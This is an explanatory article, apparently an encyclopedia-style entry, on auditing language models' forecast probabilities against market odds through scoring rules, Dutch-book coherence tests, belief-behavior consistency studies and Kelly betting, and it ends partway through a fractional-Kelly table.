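# Betting against market odds as a test of AI models' stated probabilities

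## Testing a stated probability against a market price

Betting against market odds tests the probabilities that language models give for future events. For example, a model might give a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates in March. People now consult such forecasts about elections, football matches, prices and policy decisions. One way to check them is to wait and count how often the model turns out right. Betting also compares them with the odds that a prediction market or bookmaker offers on many of the same questions. A bettor who follows the model should make money if it has information the market lacks, but should lose slowly if it has nothing to add, because betting has costs.

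A model's stated probability, p, is the number it gives when asked how likely an event is, before anyone knows the outcome. The market price, q, is the market's number for the same event.

### Contracts, odds and costs

Prediction markets sell yes/no contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prophet Arena, a forecasting benchmark built from such contracts, with propositions like "President Trump will officially meet with Emmanuel Macron." Suppose a contract costs $0.70. A buyer who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects to break even and has no reason to trade, while a buyer who thinks the chance is 80% expects to gain $0.10. This is why people read the price as the market's probability, which is a fair starting point, though prices have flaws as probabilities. Someone who thinks $0.70 is too high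 can buy the opposite contract, which pays if the event doesn't happen, for $0.30.

Real exchanges quote two prices. On Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest, the lowest asking price for a Yes contract might be 0.62 and the highest bid 0.60, a difference called the bid-ask spread. Analysts usually take the midpoint as the market's probability, as the magazine Asterisk (2026) did in a study of both exchanges, but bettors can't count on trading at that price. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) derives a betting rule that accounts for the spread. In this example, a bettor buys Yes only when the model's probability p is above 0.62, buys No only when p is below 0.60, and otherwise does nothing. A stated probability of 61.5% differs from the midpoint of 0.61, but by too little to bet on.

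Bookmakers instead quote decimal odds, which give the total returned per unit staked, including the stake. The implied probability, at which a bettor would break even on average, is 1 divided by the odds, so odds of 2.00 imply a probability of 0.5. Take an invented match with odds of 2.00 on the home side, 3.50 on a draw and 3.80 on the visitors. The implied probabilities are 0.500, 0.286 and 0.263, which add up to 1.049. The true probabilities of the three possible results must add up to 1, and the excess is the bookmaker's margin. Dividing each figure by 1.049 removes the margin and gives 0.477, 0.272 and 0.251. If those are the true chances, a bet on any of the three results returns about 0.953 per unit staked on average, a loss of nearly 5%. The total of 1.049 is close to the average of 1.05 that Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) found across the tournament's 104 matches in *FIFA World Cup 2026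 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*.

### Scoring forecasts without money

The usual way to grade a forecaster doesn't involve betting. The table gives five invented questions, two invented forecasters and a market price.

| Question | Outcome | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent wins the election | Yes | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
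| Central bank cuts rates in March | No | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Home side wins the match | No | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Oil ends the month above $80 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Bill passes by June | No | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| **Right side of 50%** | | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| **Brier score (lower is better)** | | 0.1240 | 0.1855 | 0.1515 |
| **Average log score (higher is better)** | | −0.415 | −0.662 | −0.474 |

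Accuracy is the share of questions on which the forecaster leaned the right way, and all the forecasters here have the same accuracy. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0, averaged over the questions. Almost all of the difference between the two forecasters' Brier scores comes from the football match, where both were wrong. The cautious forecaster said 0.60, for a squared difference of 0.36, and the bold one said 0.95, for a squared difference of 0.90. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It penalizes the same mistake more heavily, and a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity.

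Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) includes a one-line proof for the Brier score in its benchmark design. If a forecaster believes the chance is b and reports r, its expected score is (r − b)² + b(1 − b). The second term does not depend on r, and the first is smallest when r equals b. Scoring by the plain distance between report and outcome would reward exaggeration, because someone who believes 0.6 expects a distance of 0.48 from reporting 0.6 and only 0.40 from reporting 1.

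When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Five questions are too few to check this, so researchers sort hundreds or thousands of forecasts into bins by probability and compare each bin's average probability with how often its events occurred. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. That forecaster lacks resolution, the ability to distinguish wet days from dry ones. The Brier score rewards both resolution and calibration.

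### When a good score means little

The Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are. The rain forecaster scores 0.21, but a forecaster with the same habit who says 3% every time, on questions where only 3% of events happen, scores 0.029, which looks excellent. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, therefore compared models with a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency of Yes. On questions that resolved after mid-2025, four Claude models given only the question text scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while the constant forecast scored about 0.216. The models did extract some information from the questions, but much less than a score of 0.19 alone might suggest. Timing has a similar effect. A question that is very uncertain a week ahead may be nearly settled on the last afternoon, so Yang and colleagues excluded every forecast made within three hours of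 the end.

A more awkward problem arises when the model can see the market price. *ForecastBench*, a widely used test of forecasting models, includes the price in some of its prompts. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best earlier model on the benchmark's market questions had a Brier score of 0.109, worse than the 0.096 it would have scored by copying the price in its prompt. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the price as the most powerful single input on those questions. Leaving the price out of the prompt may not be enough if the model can search the web. In the World Cup experiment, the models' probabilities for the first-named team had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the bookmakers', even though one of the four models, Gemini, mentioned the odds in only 12% of its forecasts. Alur and colleagues blocked the largest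 prediction markets' websites for this reason.

The score gap is the market's Brier score minus the model's on the same questions, so a positive gap means the model did better. In the table, the gap is +0.0275 for the cautious forecaster and −0.034 for the bold one. A forecaster that copies the price it saw gets a gap of exactly zero, however easy the questions are.

### The audit, step by step

A betting audit uses the same three ingredients, p, q and the outcome, and turns them into money.

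First, the auditor records p and q at the same moment. A price from the day before the outcome reflects news that a model asked a month earlier could not have had. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) corrected for this by using prices from each model's training cutoff date on Manifold, a play-money market. The models still did worse, with Brier scores 1.6 to 2.6 times the market's, so later news did not explain the whole gap. *Foresight Arena* also requires each participant to submit an encrypted fingerprint of its forecasts before a deadline, which prevents secret revisions afterwards.

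Next, the auditor should fix a staking rule in advance. The simplest is to buy one Yes contract if p is above the price and one No contract if it is below. Prophet Arena's rule spends one dollar on every question, on the side where the model's probability is larger relative to the cost. Other rules stake more when p is further from the price. The best known of these, the Kelly stake, puts (p − q)/(1 − q) of the bankroll on Yes, which would be a third for the cautious forecaster on the election.

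After each event, the auditor settles the bet on the contract's terms, which can differ from the headline result. The World Cup bets, for example, settled on the score after 90 minutes, so a win on penalties counted as a draw. Finally, the auditor divides the total profit by the total amount staked to get the return on investment.

In the table, with one contract per question and no trading costs, the cautious forecaster's bets cost 2.05 and pay 3.00, a return of 46%. The bold forecaster's cost 3.55 and pay 4.00, a return of 13%, even though its Brier score was worse than the market's. Five bets prove nothing about skill, but a forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still profit. Gu and colleagues give a clearer example, in which the true chance is 0.6, the price is 0.5 and the forecaster says 0.9. The forecaster is further from the truth than the market is, but buying Yes still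 earns 10 cents a contract on average, because the forecaster only had to be right that the true chance was above the price. They also construct the reverse case, in which a forecaster more accurate than the market loses money by Kelly staking.

### Who chooses the bets

In the audit above, the model only supplies probabilities. Other experiments let the model decide what to back and how much to stake, so the returns also depend on its betting decisions. Ding and colleagues asked four assistants to give probabilities for each World Cup match and place a virtual bet of up to $100. The four agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, and their accuracies were within three percentage points of each other, but their returns ranged from −18% to +10%. Most of that spread must come from the betting, since the forecasts were so similar. Grok staked more when it was more confident, while Claude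 tended to stake more when it was less confident, often on draws and underdogs. A loss in such an experiment may come from bad probabilities or from bad use of good ones, and telling which requires applying a fixed betting rule to the recorded probabilities.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov take this as a reason not to use betting profit. They argue that profit mixes forecasting with timing, bet size and risk tolerance, whereas a proper score rewards only the probability, and that the difference in scores already compares the model with the market. The case for betting is that people who act on a forecast have to do so at a price someone offers. A Brier score penalizes every error, including errors that would change no decision, and it ignores the spread and the margin, which can wipe out a small advantage. The objection seems right about experiments where the model sizes its own bets, at least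 if the aim is to grade its forecasts. It is weaker against a fixed betting rule that the auditor announced beforehand. A score computed from p also can't show whether the model itself acts on p.

### What a usable belief would need

A working standard for acting on a model's probabilities is that they are coherent, that they add information to the market price, and that the model's own choices follow them. This standard doesn't settle whether the model "really" believes anything.

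A model's probabilities are coherent if they are consistent with one another, which can be tested without outcomes or market prices. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) treated models' probabilities as prices and computed the largest profit a bettor could guarantee. One model gave 0.4000 to a stock's return landing in one range, 0.3833 to the range next to it, and 0.8167 to the two ranges together. Since the parts add up to only 0.7833, buying a third of a $1 contract on each part and selling a third of one on the whole locks in about 1.1 cents. Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit per unit staked varied a hundredfold, from 0.002 to 0.199, while Brier scores stayed between 0.197 and 0.216. An earlier paper, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), used a related measure. Coherence doesn't require accuracy, so a forecaster who is certain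 that every stock will rise by exactly 150% would still pass the test.

The score gap and the profit from fixed-rule bets are both evidence of whether a model has information beyond the market price. A third test, combining the model's forecast with the price, can detect information that the score gap misses. On 1,610 questions from a real market, the system that Alur and colleagues built scored 0.126, clearly worse than the market's 0.111 (lower is better). Yet a combination of the two forecasts beat the market alone, so the system still added information to the price.

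Testing the last requirement involves choices that the model makes itself. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and for a decision about the same patient in another. If the stated probability reflected all the information the model was using, the decision should add nothing to a prediction of whether the patient was ill. It did add information, though only a little for the strongest models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) posed one choice in three equivalent ways: act if the probability is above 20%, act given that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or take a bet that gains 4 if the event occurs and loses 1 if it does not. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the choice was presented as a bet, which might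 be due to risk aversion or inconsistency. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Pal and colleagues in which even models with well-calibrated stated probabilities did not always act consistently on them.

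## Whether willingness to bet shows belief

Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently worked out how people's bets relate to their beliefs in the late 1920s. Ramsey wrote his essay "Truth and Probability" in 1926, but it appeared only in 1931, a year after his death. De Finetti's first papers on the subject appeared in 1930, and his *La prévision* (1937) gives the theory at length.

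Gillies's *The subjective theory* retraces how Ramsey worked out what a degree of belief is, which he needed to do before he could measure one. Ramsey first considered the strength of the feeling that comes with a belief, but rejected it because people feel almost nothing about the things they are surest of. Gillies gives the example of cutting a slice of bread, which people do without feeling strongly that it will nourish them. Ramsey concluded that the degree of a belief is roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it." Betting is a convenient action to study because bets have numerical odds. Ramsey also thought it less artificial than it sounds, since anyone who walks to the station is in a sense betting that a train will run.

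To measure how strongly Mr B believes that it will rain tomorrow, a psychologist asks him to name a price for a contract that pays £1 if it rains. The psychologist then decides whether to buy from him or sell to him at that price, and how many contracts to trade. Mr B would quote a low price if he knew he would be buying, and a high one if he knew he would be selling. Since he doesn't know, it is safest to quote what he thinks the contract is worth, and that price is his degree of belief. A bet on a prediction market reveals less, because someone who buys at 0.62 shows only that their degree of belief is above 0.62.

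### A sure loss from inconsistent prices

This procedure doesn't force Mr B to quote prices that follow the rules of probability. Suppose he prices rain at 60% and no rain at 50%. The psychologist sells him one £1 contract on each, for £1.10 in total, and exactly one of them will pay out.

| | It rains | It doesn't rain |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologist receives for both contracts | +1.10 | +1.10 |
| Psychologist pays on the rain contract | −1.00 | 0 |
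| Psychologist pays on the no-rain contract | 0 | −1.00 |
| **Profit** | **+0.10** | **+0.10** |

A set of bets that makes money whatever happens is called a Dutch book. If Mr B had instead priced rain at 60% and no rain at 30%, the psychologist would buy both contracts from him for £0.90 and collect £1 either way. Mr B can avoid this only if his two prices add up to 100%. Similar arguments show that he must price an event that is certain to happen at 100%, and must price "rain or snow but not both" at the sum of his prices for "rain but no snow" and "snow but no rain".

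Ramsey and de Finetti's theorem is that prices allow no Dutch book if and only if they obey the axioms of probability. Examples like the one above show that prices that break the axioms allow a Dutch book. For the converse, suppose that all of Mr B's prices come from a single probability distribution. Each bet at those prices then has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, and so does any combination of them, so no combination can make a profit in every possible case.

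Mr B's prices are at fault even if he never takes both bets and so never suffers the loss, because the two contracts together are worth exactly £1 and he valued them at £1.10. Most people who had bought the rain contract at 60% would notice the problem when someone offered them the other at 50%. Ramsey made the same point without a cunning bettor. He argued that if someone broke the laws of probability, their choices would depend on the form in which the options were presented, which he thought absurd. His version matters for language models because their answers often do depend on wording.

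The theorem also allows people to assign very different probabilities to the same event. Mr B may price rain at 60% and no rain at 40%, while his neighbor, who has read the same forecast, prices them at 10% and 90%. Neither is open to a Dutch book, and on the subjective theory neither is irrational.

### Objections and replies

The value of an extra pound varies between people and with a person's wealth. Suppose Mr B has £500 in savings, each doubling of his wealth matters equally to him, and he thinks rain has a 50% chance. He would pay up to about 49.9% of the face value of a contract that pays £5 if it rains, which is close to his belief. He would pay only up to 38.2% for a contract that pays £500, because losing a large sum would hurt him more than winning the same sum would help.

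The simplest remedy is to bet in money, as de Finetti did in his early papers, but to keep the stakes small. Ramsey considered small money bets in his 1926 essay but objected that people don't bother about trifles, so he built a scale of value to replace money. He started with a proposition that the person believes to degree one half and doesn't care about in itself, such as how a particular coin will land. Offering prizes on that coin shows which outcomes lie midway in value between others, and repeating this fills in the scale. If the person is then indifferent between a sure outcome worth 60 and a gamble worth 100 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, their degree of belief in rain is 60%. Gillies doubts that anyone could build such a scale in practice, since it requires comparing, for example, the pleasure of an hour's swimming with that of an hour's reading. He prefers money bets small enough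 to do no financial harm but large enough to make the bettor think, which seems right for most practical purposes.

A bet can also change the thing it is supposed to measure. Rabinowicz and Eriksson, in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, argue that whether a person accepts a bet depends on what she would believe if someone offered it to her, which may differ from what she believes now. If a friend at the central bank offers her a bet on interest rates, the offer is itself evidence about rates. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* adds that the bet may affect the event. A runner who bets on finishing a marathon has a new reason to finish. In an extreme case, a person may be very confident that nobody will offer her a bet today, yet she would never bet on it, because the offer itself would prove her wrong.

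Hiding which side Mr B will take removes some of this interference, because he can't infer anything from the psychologist's choice of side. Choosing events that he can't influence removes more. Neither helps with the belief that no one will offer a bet, so a degree of belief can't always be the same thing as a betting price. Small bets don't affect elections, football matches or interest rates, though, so for these the remaining worry is that the offer may change the bettor's mind.

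In "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek raise the more basic objection that someone could have degrees of belief and no inclination to bet. They imagine a Zen monk who thinks rain more likely than snow but is indifferent to every outcome, and so has no preference among bets. If such a monk is possible, degrees of belief can't consist of betting dispositions. Eriksson and Hájek suggest treating degree of belief as a basic concept that needs no definition in other terms. A defender of the betting account can give up the definition and still use bets to measure belief, just as a column of mercury measures temperature under the right conditions even though temperature is not the column's height. Ramsey himself later dropped the psychological reading of his first account. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a postscript from 1929, he treated subjective probability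 as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximize expected utility.

The betting method has limits as a way to measure belief. Gillies thinks it fails for universal scientific laws, because no finite number of observations could prove such a law true, so someone who bet on it could never collect. The method also makes beliefs look more precise than they are, since nobody believes to a degree of exactly 0.6137 that it will rain. De Finetti accepted that exact degrees of belief are a fiction, but he considered it a useful one as long as people treat the results as approximate.

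### What carries over to a language model

A language model seems like the monk. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a researcher can offer a model a dollar for a correct forecast, or promise to pay it according to its Brier score, but the model can't receive the money and there is little reason to think it would care. They add that it isn't clear that models have preferences, and that their behavior is almost entirely text. They conclude that betting and scoring rules don't work for drawing honest beliefs out of models.

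Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth. Researchers can read every internal value in a model, which they can't do with a brain, and can train a small separate program, called a probe, to decode what those values represent. Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for counting what a probe finds as belief-like. It should be accurate on matters the model can be expected to know about, coherent enough that a claim and its negation don't both come out as likely, and uniform, meaning that it works the same way across different subjects. The model should also use it to produce its outputs. A representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

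This argument is strong against the idea that play money gives a model an incentive to be honest, but weaker against tests that don't rely on incentives. Suppose a doctor tells a model that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm and asks whether to test a patient. The model's answer can agree or disagree with the probability it gives, whether or not the model wants anything. Gillies's Mr B has to cooperate with the psychologist in any case, and models trained to follow instructions usually cooperate. Their behavior has also become less limited since 2024. The assistants that bet on 104 World Cup matches are an example.

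The four requirements also help show what tests on a model's outputs can establish. Checking whether the model's probabilities allow a Dutch book tests coherence. Asking for a decision as well as a probability tests something close to use, although it can't show which internal process produced either answer. Repeating both tests in different fields gives evidence about uniformity. Testing accuracy requires comparing the probabilities with actual outcomes.

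A person who quotes two prices is the same person both times and remembers the first, whereas a model starts each conversation afresh. Asking it about rain in one conversation and no rain in another may be more like asking two copies of one person who can't confer. Each copy's answers might be consistent within its own conversation but inconsistent with the other's. This hardly excuses the inconsistency for someone relying on the answers, since users do ask questions in separate conversations. But it complicates any claim that the model itself believes rain is 60% likely.

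### Dutch books against 15 models

Andrews and Sarkar took the psychologist's role against language models. They defined events using stock returns so that they would know the exact logical relations between the events. For each of 100 pairs of a stock and a date between August and December 2025, a model saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, but not the stock's name. Andrews and Sarkar divided the next day's return into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. Each event was a selection of one, two or three of these ranges, which gives 14 events. The model gave a probability for each event to four decimal places, using a separate session for each one.

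A bettor facing those 14 prices has to choose how much to stake on each event. Write pᵢ for the stated probability of event i and bᵢ for the stake on it, with a negative stake meaning a bet against. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens when the return lands in range j, and 0 otherwise. The profit when range j comes up is then the sum of bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) over all the events. The bettor wants the stakes that make the worst of the four possible profits as large as possible, with total stakes of at most 1:

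max over b, with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1, of minⱼ Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

A linear program, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints, finds the exact answer. For Mr B's prices of 60% and 50%, the best plan is to sell him half a contract on each, which guarantees a profit of 5 pence. Andrews and Sarkar show that this guaranteed profit equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, measured by the largest change to any one number. The nearest coherent pair to 60% and 50% is 55% and 45%, which changes each number by 5 points.

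The hundredfold range across the 15 models can therefore be expressed in percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the most coherent. The profit from its inconsistencies averaged 0.2 cents per dollar staked, so moving its probabilities by about a fifth of a point would typically have made them consistent. That is small, but rounding to four decimals could explain at most 0.005 cents, and the profit reached a full cent on 6 of the 100 stock-days. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent. On average, at least one of its 14 probabilities was about 20 points away from its value in any coherent set.

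Coherence separated the models more clearly than accuracy did. Guaranteed profit differed by a statistically significant amount in 101 of the 105 pairs of models, while Brier score did so in only 32. This makes the test useful for comparing models quickly, and it works before outcomes are known. Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about returns on single days two, five and ten years ahead and found guaranteed profits of 0.7 to 0.8 cents.

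Events with more logical connections produced more incoherence. When the questions covered two stocks, adding the 16 events that combine a range for one stock with a range for the other more than doubled the guaranteed profit, raising it by 0.24 cents. Some increase might be expected, because adding events gives the bettor more possible bets and can never reduce the best guaranteed profit. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of eight events. In one kind of set, four of the events together made up exactly another event in the set, and in the other kind they didn't. The guaranteed profit was 0.10 cents higher in the connected sets when the events spanned two stocks, and 0.21 cents higher when they spanned two days.

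The wording of the prompt had larger effects. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes from the person asking, most of which had no bearing on the stock. Mentioning that morning's coffee or a phone battery at 70% made the model less coherent. An expression of optimism and an amateur's gut feeling that the probability was around 70% increased incoherence the most. Some of these notes increased it tenfold. The notes containing numbers may do this by pulling every answer toward the same figure. If a mention of 70% raises the model's probabilities for both an event and its opposite, the two add up to more than 100%, and a bettor can profit by selling bets on both. Ramsey's complaint about choices that depend on the form of the question applies almost word for word.

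Relevant information could also make the model less coherent. A table of how often past returns had fallen in each range made it more coherent, but telling it to count those returns itself and adjust from there made it much less so. Adding the company's name and a news headline also made it considerably less coherent. This is a little worrying for forecasting systems, which usually give models the news, although the prompt experiments covered only GPT-OSS-120B and one kind of event.

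Randomness explains little of this incoherence. The model gave the same answer in all five repetitions of a question 95% of the time, and averaging the repetitions reduced the incoherence only modestly. Asking about all 14 events in one query, however, removed nearly all of it. The model can apparently keep its numbers consistent when related questions are asked together, but not when each is asked alone. It is hard to say which set of answers shows its "real" beliefs. Andrews and Sarkar say they measure a property of responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs.

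### One number behind many answers

A model can state coherent probabilities and still ignore them when it acts. For example, it could give 70% to an event and 30% to its opposite in every conversation, then make decisions by some unrelated habit. Smolin and Wilder compared different ways of posing the same choice, and also developed a test of whether a single degree of belief can account for both a model's probabilities and its decisions.

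Smolin and Wilder took cases from three fields. In medicine, the model judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease. It also read transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who has a hidden role, and judged whether a given player was the werewolf. Finally, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. They collected 16 separate answers for each of 500 cases per field. The answers were either probabilities, given as numbers, multiple-choice ranges or verbal ratings, or decisions, including bets at stated odds.

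They then assumed that one hidden number, z, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. When the instructions imply that the model should act above a threshold τ, its chance of acting is

logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x). For a bet that gains 2 if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't, τ is one third. A model that follows its instructions perfectly has α equal to zero and a very large β, so that it always acts when z is above one third and never when it is below. A small β means noisy choices, and α shifts the threshold away from the one in the instructions. A model that says 60% and still refuses this bet, which has an expected gain of 0.8, either has a displaced threshold or is not working from a single number at all.

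Smolin and Wilder distinguished these possibilities by prediction. They estimated z for new cases from the probability answers alone and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time (guessing would give 50%) and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number didn't detectably improve them. For the strongest models, the method also predicted choices posed in a way that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting it, such as bets.

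The 16 answers came from separate prompts, so their agreement is better evidence than agreement within one conversation would be. A model that has just written 70% and then sees a threshold of 20% only needs to compare two numbers, but agreement across separate prompts had to come from how the model judged the case. It also answers part of Herrmann and Levinstein's worry about payment, because bets without real money still agreed with the other answers. Stated probabilities were fairly good measurements of z, especially in capable models, which supports the ordinary practice of asking for a number and treating it as what the model thinks.

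A finding by Smolin and Wilder complicates that practice. They let a model reason about a case for a while, then split the conversation into branches and asked for its judgment separately in each. The model's beliefs changed meaningfully as it reasoned, so its degree of belief in a given conversation can differ from its usual one. A researcher who asks for a probability in one conversation and a bet in another might find a mismatch because the model reasoned differently in each, even if its bets match its stated probabilities within any single conversation.

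*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues for a similar link between a model's confidence in its own answers and its behavior. The models saw a multiple-choice question with the answer they had given earlier, and rated their confidence by choosing one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain," each covering a tenth of the probability scale.

### Play money as a sign of confidence

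Stakes can also vary with confidence when nobody asks for a probability. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, had six models answer 100 math and logic questions, and asked three others (Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max) to predict which answers were right. Each run had 600 predictions, split into four rounds with feedback after each round. The models only made predictions in nine runs, and in another nine they also staked between 1 and 100,000 units of a fictional currency on each prediction, at even odds, starting with 1,000,000 units.

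Predictions were right 81.5% of the time with betting and 79.1% without it (p = .089), meaning that a difference at least this large would turn up about 9% of the time if betting had no effect. Todasco treats the difference as inconclusive. A simple rule would also have beaten the average in either condition. Four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, while the other two answered 22% and 38% correctly, so always predicting success for the four and failure for the two would have been right 86.2% of the time. Accuracy improved more from the first round to the last in the betting runs, by 12.0 points compared with 2.9 (p = .011), but those runs also started 4.1 points lower.

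The relation between stakes and accuracy is more striking.

| Stake | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Above 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Part of this pattern may come from the design. The stakes in a round couldn't total more than the current balance, so the 150 bets in the first round could average at most about 6,700 units. By the last round the average balance had grown to 4.3 million, which raised that limit to about 28,700. Accuracy in the betting runs rose over the same period from 75.3% to 87.2%. Late bets were therefore likely to be larger and more often right, even if the models' stakes didn't depend on their confidence in individual predictions. In one run, Qwen staked a single unit on every prediction in the first round, which accounts for more than a sixth of the smallest bets. Comparing large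 and small stakes within the same round would show how much of the pattern remains. Some of it probably would, since only two of the 170 largest bets lost.

Even then, the stakes couldn't be converted back into probabilities. A bettor who wanted only the highest expected balance would put close to the maximum on the ten surest predictions in the first round and one unit on each of the others, while a more cautious bettor with the same beliefs would spread the money out. The old objection about the value of money applies here too, since nobody knows how much the model values the fictional currency. Todasco also never asked for probabilities, so the experiment shows that larger stakes went with correct predictions, but not that they matched the confidence the models would have stated.

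### Coherent and wrong

Suppose a model gives a 70% chance to a rate cut, buys the contract at 60 cents and refuses it at 75. Its choices match its stated probabilities, and no one can make a Dutch book against it. But if cuts happen in only half of such cases, it loses an average of 10 cents each time it buys at 60. Unlike Mr B's loss, which was certain before the weather was known, this one appears only on average, after enough outcomes.

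In Andrews and Sarkar's data, the more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. That may be because better models are better at both, and several of the 15 models had training data that might have included the stock returns. The correlation can help readers guess which model is likely to forecast well, but it doesn't make a particular forecast of 70% worth acting on.

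De Finetti used to have his students quote prices on Italian football matches, and he invited the porter to join in. According to Gillies, the porter nearly always did best, because he knew more about football than anyone else. Checking everyone's prices for Dutch books wouldn't have shown that he was the best.

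## How scores, profits and Kelly growth are related

How much the porter could have earned from his knowledge of football depends on the odds and how he sized his bets. Two common ways of sizing bets correspond to scoring rules: Kelly stakes to the log score, and stakes proportional to the difference between p and q to the Brier score. These links show when a forecaster who is more accurate than the market will profit, and when a less accurate one will too.

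Suppose a contract on a rate cut costs 0.50, a model gives the cut a 90% chance, and the true chance, p\*, is 60%. The earlier example by Gu and colleagues uses these numbers, and Hubáček and Šír (2020) had already used them to make the same point in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*. Nobody observes p\* in practice, but we can assume a value to calculate what each betting rule would earn on average.

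### Kelly stakes and the log score

A bettor with an advantage who stakes the whole bankroll on every favorable bet has the highest expected wealth but goes broke at the first loss. Small fixed stakes are safer but don't compound. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, found the stakes between these extremes that make capital grow fastest for a gambler who receives tips over a communication channel. At fair odds, this maximum growth rate equals the rate at which the channel transmits information. For example, tips that correctly predict a fair coin 60% of the time carry about 0.029 bits per toss, and a gambler who makes the best use of them can grow a bankroll by about 2.0% per toss.

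Kelly's criterion is to stake the share of the bankroll that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. For a contract at price q, that share is f = (p − q)/(1 − q). In the rate-cut case it is 0.4/0.5, or 80% of the bankroll, which would be the best stake if the true chance were 90%.

Start with a bankroll of 1. The bettor spends f and gets f/q contracts, each paying 1 if the event happens.

- If it happens, the bankroll becomes 1 − f + f/q = 1 + (p − q)/q = p/q.
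- If it doesn't, the bankroll becomes 1 − f = (1 − p)/(1 − q).

The bankroll is therefore multiplied by 1.8 if there is a rate cut and by 0.2 if there isn't. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) derives the same two factors and shows that they also hold when p is below the price and the bettor buys No.

After many bets, the bankroll is the product of these factors, so its logarithm is a sum of terms, each either ln p − ln q or ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − q). Without costs, a full Kelly bettor's log growth therefore equals the model's log score minus the market's.

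On the five invented questions in the first table, the cautious forecaster would gain 34% by betting full Kelly on each in turn. The bold forecaster would lose 61% of its bankroll this way, although it earned 13% by buying one contract per question. Most of the loss comes from the football match, where the bold forecaster gave the actual result a 5% chance and the market gave it 35%. That bet alone would divide the bankroll by seven.

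The expected growth also has a general form, which Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, state in introducing a test where models bet through a football season:

expected log growth = D(p\*‖q) − D(p\*‖p)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a yes/no event, D(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)], which is zero when a equals b and positive otherwise. The bankroll grows if the model's divergence from the truth is smaller than the market's. In the rate-cut case, the market's divergence is 0.020 and the model's is 0.311, so expected log growth is −0.291. Since e^(−0.291) ≈ 0.747, the bankroll typically shrinks by about 25% per bet.

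The average bankroll grows even though the typical one shrinks. The expected bankroll after one bet is 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.16 times the starting amount, a gain of 16%. But in a run of ten bets with the expected six wins and four losses, the bankroll ends at 1.8⁶ × 0.2⁴, or 5% of where it started. A few very lucky runs raise the average, and a bettor with one bankroll is unlikely to have one of them.

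### Betting a fraction of Kelly

The model in this case stakes 80% of its bankroll, but the best stake at a true chance of 60% is 20%. Hubáček and Šír explain that staking more than the correct Kelly amount lowers long-run growth, and that a bettor who follows the formula can do this by accident because p is only an estimate. The usual protection is fractional Kelly, which stakes a fixed fraction, λ, of the stake the formula gives.

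| Fraction of Kelly (λ) | Share staked | Bankroll after a cut | Bankroll after no cut | Typical growth per bet | Average growth per bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.8 | 0.2 | −25.3% | +16% |
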